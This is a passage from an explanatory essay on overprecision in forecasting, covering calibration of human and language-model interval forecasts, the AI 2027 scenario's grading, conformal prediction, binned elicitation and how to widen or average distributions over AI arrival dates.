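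These results are not enough to conclude that people who follow AI are calibrated about it. There were only seven outcomes, all forecast one year ahead, and the people who chose to give intervals may have been the more practised forecasters. An 80% interval also has to contain the outcome less often than a 90% one. If people give much the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, their hit rate would have been 13 percentage points too low had they been asked for 90% intervals.

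Revenue, which has no natural upper limit, had the lowest hit rate. Many of the respondents who explained their reasoning expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

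The median forecasts were too low for progress on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for progress on SWE-bench Verified and for public concern. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

#### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over the work of programmers and then becoming superintelligent, both within 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year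 instead of $18 billion. Later in 2026, the project's staff regraded the scenario after dropping some older predictions, and raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace.

These grades don't measure interval width, because a scenario follows a single path. They do not quite test the authors' central estimates either. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It was not their median, the year by which they thought the chance of AGI reached 50%. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median comes after its peak. In April 2025, two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, had median dates for AGI of 2028 and 2031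 respectively.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Their earlier revisions had gone the other way and been much larger. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031. People should change their forecasts when they learn something new, so a revision doesn't count as a miss. Still, anyone whose 2018 range extended only ten years either side of 2070 would have had to abandon it within five years.

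The AI Futures Project's staff did well on questions with a one-year horizon. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey for 2025. Each did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

### Intervals produced by language models

Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested several models on FermiEval, a set of estimation problems from a school science competition. One problem asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, in this case 10¹³. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time.

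As with people, asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to the hit rate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had a hit rate of 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only a slice of its own probability distribution, with the slice's position changing at random each time it is asked. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval that spans the whole slice will contain the truth only 65% of the time.

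If this is right, asking the same question many times would solve the problem. A slice that holds 65% of the probability can start anywhere from 0 to 35% of the way through the distribution. When asked for its 0.05 fractile, the model gives the point 5% of the way into the slice, which is 3.25 percentage points past the start. One slice in twenty starts below 1.75%, so the 0.05 fractile of all the lower limits the model gives is at 1.75 + 3.25 = 5%, as it should be. The theory explains why hit rates stop rising, but it assumes that the slices fall evenly across the distribution.

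Epstein and colleagues also built intervals much as SPIES does, from the probability GPT-4o mini gave to each possible power of ten. This raised the hit rate of its 90% intervals from 63% to 85%. Simply widening intervals can raise the hit rate, so the researchers also used the interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the interval and the true value. Lower scores are better. The new intervals scored worse than the old ones at 90% (33.3 compared with 27.9) but better at 95% and 99%.

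The models in that study were small and are now old, but Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found even lower hit rates with eleven newer ones. They asked the models for 95% intervals for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Hit rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 43% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 10%. Longer reasoning widened the intervals but did not reliably raise the hit rate. The models' estimates of American health statistics were also far too low, with a median of 18% when the true median was 40%.

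Models did better on real forecasts. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% intervals for 1,000 quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver supply shortfall. The models could search news articles published up to August 2025. Hit rates ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. All the models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Most had hit rates above 80% for quantities between 1 and 10, but below 65% for quantities over 100,000.

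Hit rates depend heavily on the type of question. Claude Opus 4.5 took both tests, and its 90% intervals for future quantities contained the true value 65 to 73% of the time, depending on how long it reasoned, while its 95% intervals for population statistics did so only 43% of the time.

Like people, models may be better at judging a range than at choosing one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against American life tables. Five models trained to reason before answering gave an average probability of 53.5%, close to the true figure of 54.2%. Six models without that training were overconfident, giving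 an average of 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%.

A good average can hide errors in opposite directions. Models gave the one-year range, the hardest, an average probability of 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%, but they tended to be underconfident on easier questions. The models in this study were not asked to choose endpoints for the same questions, so the comparison with interval forecasts is only suggestive.

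### Correcting intervals with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that restores the hit rate by widening new intervals according to how badly earlier ones missed. It needs a set of questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues applied it in four steps:

1. Ask the model for an interval from *L* to *U* on each of *n* questions with known answers.
2. Score each interval by how far the true value *y* lies outside it, using the larger of *L* − *y* and *y* − *U*. The score is negative if the interval contains the truth.
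3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% interval, pick the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. Subtract *q* from the lower limit of every new interval and add it to the upper limit.

With 19 known answers, *q* is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 3, an interval from 10⁴ to 10⁶ widens by three powers of ten at each end, becoming 10¹ to 10⁹. The method works for the same reason that a range based on recalled cases has a predictable hit rate. If the new question is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than *q*, in which case the widened interval contains the true answer.

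This argument holds regardless of why the original intervals were too narrow. Higher confidence requires more known answers, at least 9 for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. On FermiEval, the correction brought hit rates close to their targets at every confidence level. It also improved interval scores by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals, so the higher hit rates more than made up for the extra width.

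Hobor and colleagues multiplied interval widths instead of adding a fixed amount, because their questions ranged from percentages to salaries. Hit rates rose to about 95% for most models and topics, with typical multipliers of 2 to 5. They describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but under their formula the new interval extends that multiple of the old width on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide. Yaniv and Foster's respondents would have needed a median factor of 17 to reach the same target.

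The guarantee holds only on average across many questions, so a corrected interval can still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. It also fails if the new questions differ from those used for the correction. In the surveys of AI researchers, for example, the intervals from 2016 had failed only once by 2023, so a correction based on them would have widened the 2022 intervals little or not at all, yet eight of those were too late. No such correction can be calculated for the arrival of advanced AI, because there is no set of similar events with known dates.

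## Whether and how to widen a distribution over AI dates

Forecasters have no record of similar events from which to calculate a correction, so they have to decide by argument how wide their AI timelines should be. One argument starts from their disagreement with one another.

### The case for a broad distribution

Well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, even though nearly all of them revise their forecasts as evidence comes in. Someone whose distribution covers only a few years assigns almost no probability to the dates that other, equally informed people expect. Some of those people work in other fields and rely on evidence that no one person can fully assess.

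Many forecasters also hold broad distributions. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon, thought in early 2026 that 2028 was the most likely year for it to arrive. But he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050.

If a broad distribution is right, plans should fit its whole range. Kokotajlo's distribution gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. On those figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Uncertainty also doesn't justify a minister in picking a convenient date from the range, or in waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since that may not happen until the AI arrives. Slow projects remain worthwhile too. If there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the world within five years, a book that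 needs five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

Some people accept the broad distribution but not this advice. They think most people should still plan for an early arrival, because fewer people are preparing for one, it is more dangerous, and a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. Their objection is about where effort does the most good, so it is no reason to narrow the distribution.

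The case assumes, less convincingly, that the people who disagree are about equally reliable. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, but the results give some reason not to weight every group equally.

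Disagreement also rules out very narrow distributions, but it doesn't show how wide a distribution should be. Forecasters' distributions may not need widening if they are already broad.

### Rescaling by past errors

The most direct way to widen an interval is to multiply its width by a factor based on how often past intervals contained the truth. Suppose people's 90% intervals contain the truth only 50% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, a range containing half of them extends 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and a range containing 90% extends 1.645. The intervals should therefore be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674).

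For dates, this calculation works better on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the waiting time covers the same distance. Suppose a forecaster's median is 6 years from now and the 90% interval runs from 3 to 12 years. The limits are the median divided by 2 and multiplied by 2. Widening the interval by a factor of 2.44 on the logarithmic scale changes that 2 to 2 to the power of 2.44, or 5.4, so the new interval runs from 1.1 to 33 years. On an ordinary scale, the same factor would put the lower limit more than a year in the past.

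The table compares this correction with a different one, which leaves the proportions of the interval alone and makes every date a third sooner.

| | Original forecast | Widened 2.4 times | Moved a third sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 90% interval | 3 to 12 years | 1.1 to 33 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 0.5% | 14% | 5% |
| Chance of waiting more than 20 years | 0.2% | 12% | under 0.01% |

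Widening a distribution makes both tails heavier without moving the median, which suits a forecaster whose past errors went in both directions. If almost everyone has underestimated the pace of progress, as Todd found for the recent past, the median should also move earlier. It is hard to say how far, because forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. Progress in 2025 was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, while AI revenue that year was higher than most forecasts.

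The factor of 2.4 depends on a hit rate of 50%, which comes mainly from general-knowledge questions. In Epoch AI's survey about the end of 2025, 80% intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time. With those figures, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.07, and the interval in the example would run from 2.9 to 12.6 years. But accuracy a year ahead is weak evidence about accuracy decades ahead. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, since some of the errors Yaniv and Foster found were enormous.

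The same forecast can also be corrected twice by mistake. A forecaster who knows about overprecision may already have widened the range, and if someone else applies the factor again, the example's 90% interval stretches from five weeks to about 370 years. To avoid this, forecasters can write down the first range that seems reasonable, without thinking about its hit rate, and widen it once. That works for a person's own estimates, but readers of a published forecast seldom know whether its maker has already widened it. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 ran from about 1 to 25 years ahead, which is wider than the example's 80% interval even after widening (1.6 to 22 years).

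Under the logarithmic score, failing to widen a distribution that is too narrow loses more points than widening a correct one by the same factor. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecaster placed on the actual outcome. For bell curves with the right centre, widening a correct distribution 2.44 times loses 0.48 points on average, while failing to widen one that is too narrow by that factor loses 1.59. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore widen under this score, but by less than the full factor.

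### Putting dates into bins

With SPIES, forecasters give probabilities and don't have to choose a factor. Suppose that in December 2026 someone divides the future into seven periods and assigns them the following invented probabilities.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% |
| 2028–29 | 20% |
| 2030–32 | 25% |
| 2033–36 | 15% |
| 2037–46 | 15% |
| 2047–76 | 8% |
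| Later or never | 7% |

The algorithm starts with 2030–32, then adds 2028–29, 2033–36, 2037–46 and the period up to the end of 2027, in that order, for a total of 85%. The remaining 5% comes from 2047–76, which holds 8%, so the algorithm adds the first five eighths of those 30 years. The 90% interval runs from now to about 2065.

All the probability that the SPIES interval excludes lies at the late end. The range between the 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles would start around mid-2027 and have no definite end, because only 93% of the probability falls before 2077. A reader who mistook the SPIES interval for this central range would put the chance of a wait beyond 2065 at 5%, when this forecaster puts it at 10%.

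The bins affect the result even if the person's beliefs do not change. The algorithm assumes that probability is spread evenly within a bin, so it treats 2050 and 2070 as equally likely. Suppose the questioner splits 2047–76 in two, and the person gives 5% to 2047–56 and 3% to 2057–76. The total is still 8%, but the interval now ends in 2056.

Partition dependence could change the stated probabilities too. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance of arrival before 2030, 40% in 2030–36 and 30% later or never. The table applies the formula for the pull towards equal shares to these beliefs, again with *w* at 0.3, using two sets of six bins. One set has three bins before 2030 and one after 2036, and the other has one before 2030 and four after 2036.

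| Period | Belief | Stated, with more early bins | Stated, with more late bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 36% | 26% |
| 2030–36 | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| After 2036, or never | 30% | 26% | 41% |

A questioner could thus make the same person seem to expect AI early or late by choosing different bins. The real effect may be smaller, since adding remote bins did not widen people's intervals in the Washington temperature experiment. Giving different people different bins would at least show how much the answers depend on the bins.

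No published study appears to have tested SPIES on AI dates. Metaculus already asks its users for a full distribution on questions about dates or quantities, which amounts to the first step of SPIES. For those users, SPIES would mostly add visible bins.

Open-ended questions about dates should also let forecasters say that the event may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a two-step question that its panel answered in April and May. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen. The median expert gave 80% for the first step and 2050 for the second, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying these medians is only approximate, but it implies a 40% chance of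 AGI by 2050 and an overall median between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 alone as the experts' median leaves out the chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists before 2100.

#### What happens when the question about AI dates changes

The nearest evidence on question formats comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Half the researchers gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and stated the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then. The first format resembles choosing the endpoints of an interval, and the second resembles judging a range that someone else has chosen.

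One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The survey's 50% point for this milestone was 17 years away among researchers who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The fixed-year format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

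*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the survey answers before any curve-fitting. When asked for years, the median researcher gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. When asked for probabilities, the median researcher gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

Measured in years, the second distribution is wider as well as later, with 30 years between its 10% and 50% points compared with 15 in the first. But in both formats the 50% point is four times as far away as the 10% point, so on a logarithmic scale the format seems to have moved this half of the distribution without widening it. SPIES, by contrast, mainly widened intervals. Perhaps researchers took the fixed years of 10, 20 and 40 as a hint about which dates were reasonable. The survey cannot show which format is better calibrated, because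 the milestone has not yet been reached.

AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024. Its report is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Averaging forecasters who disagree

Averaging several people's distributions adds their disagreement to the width of the result. The simplest method takes the mean of their probabilities for each date. The variance of the combined distribution equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two forecasters expect AI in 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 25), or 5.8 years.

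Taking the median forecaster's probability at each date loses much of that extra width, as three invented forecasters show.

| Chance of arrival by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 2% | 24% | 10% |
| 2040 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2070 | 98% | 90% | 40% | 76% | 90% |

Both averages reach 50% in 2040. The median puts 80% of the probability between 2030 and 2070, compared with 52% for the mean. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 survey, where the median always produced the more concentrated distribution. Adamczewski nevertheless used the median for the main result, with very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

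A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. Two forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, and if the first falls to 0.1%, the result falls to 1.0%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%. Giving extreme forecasts more influence makes sense if they reflect real knowledge, but in a group prone to overprecision they may be the least trustworthy. The method also failed on the survey data, because many researchers' fitted curves gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they determined the average by themselves.

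For someone worried about overprecision, the ordinary mean is better because it preserves the disagreement between forecasters and doesn't give extra weight to extreme confidence. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, like the one that made AI researchers' dates too late in 2022. Averaging also works less well if forecasters moved towards one another's views before publishing. Their distributions then look like independent opinions that happen to agree, and the average comes out too narrow. Some forecasters publish numbers close to what they thought before deferring to anyone, partly to prevent this.

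### What extra width cannot repair

A wide distribution allows for error in a model but does not show where the error is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the forecasters' earlier method of predicting when AI would replace human programmers. The method extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagreed about the shape of the trend in ways that could lead to vastly different dates. The forecasters added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers, and became somewhat more confident.

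Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model distribution had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

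A wider forecast would have made the speed-up less surprising. If the forecast followed a bell curve, widening it 2.4 times would have raised the chance of the speed-up from 4% to about 24%. It would also have made a slowdown more likely, and the forecasters would still have had to work out what their model had missed. They examined several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. They treated the speed-up as a sign that their model was wrong, although a single 4% event does not refute a model.

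Vague definitions cause a different problem. The survey by Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. Yet the surveyed researchers' 50% date was 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined in terms of all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but the occupations question followed several others about particular jobs, and only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

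"Transformative AI" can mean AI that could take over the world, AI that leaves half of all workers permanently unemployable, or AI that doubles the pace of technological progress. These might happen years apart. A single distribution wide enough for all of them mixes uncertainty about the future with uncertainty about what the term means, so separate distributions would be more useful. But an exact definition can draw attention to details that matter little. Someone forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs may spend most of their effort on the last few jobs, which have little to do with when AI becomes dangerous.

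Listeners also learn less from a wide range. Most people would hear "between 2027 and some time after 2050" as no forecast at all, though they would take a median of 2030 as a firm date. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points of the distribution, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for the 2023 survey, with tasks and occupations combined. Two points show how uncertain the forecast is and still commit the forecaster to a claim that events can contradict.

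Some philosophers and statisticians object to any single distribution, however wide, because it implies exact probabilities that the evidence cannot support. They would represent belief by a set of distributions. The chance of arrival by 2040 in the invented forecasts above would be "between 10% and 90%" instead of 50%. The survey results lend this view some support, since researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 20 years in one format and a 30% chance in the other. But a set of distributions often fails to rank the choices. A project that pays off only if AI arrives after 2040 is very likely to pay off at one end of that range and unlikely to at the other, so its funder must still decide how much weight to give each end.
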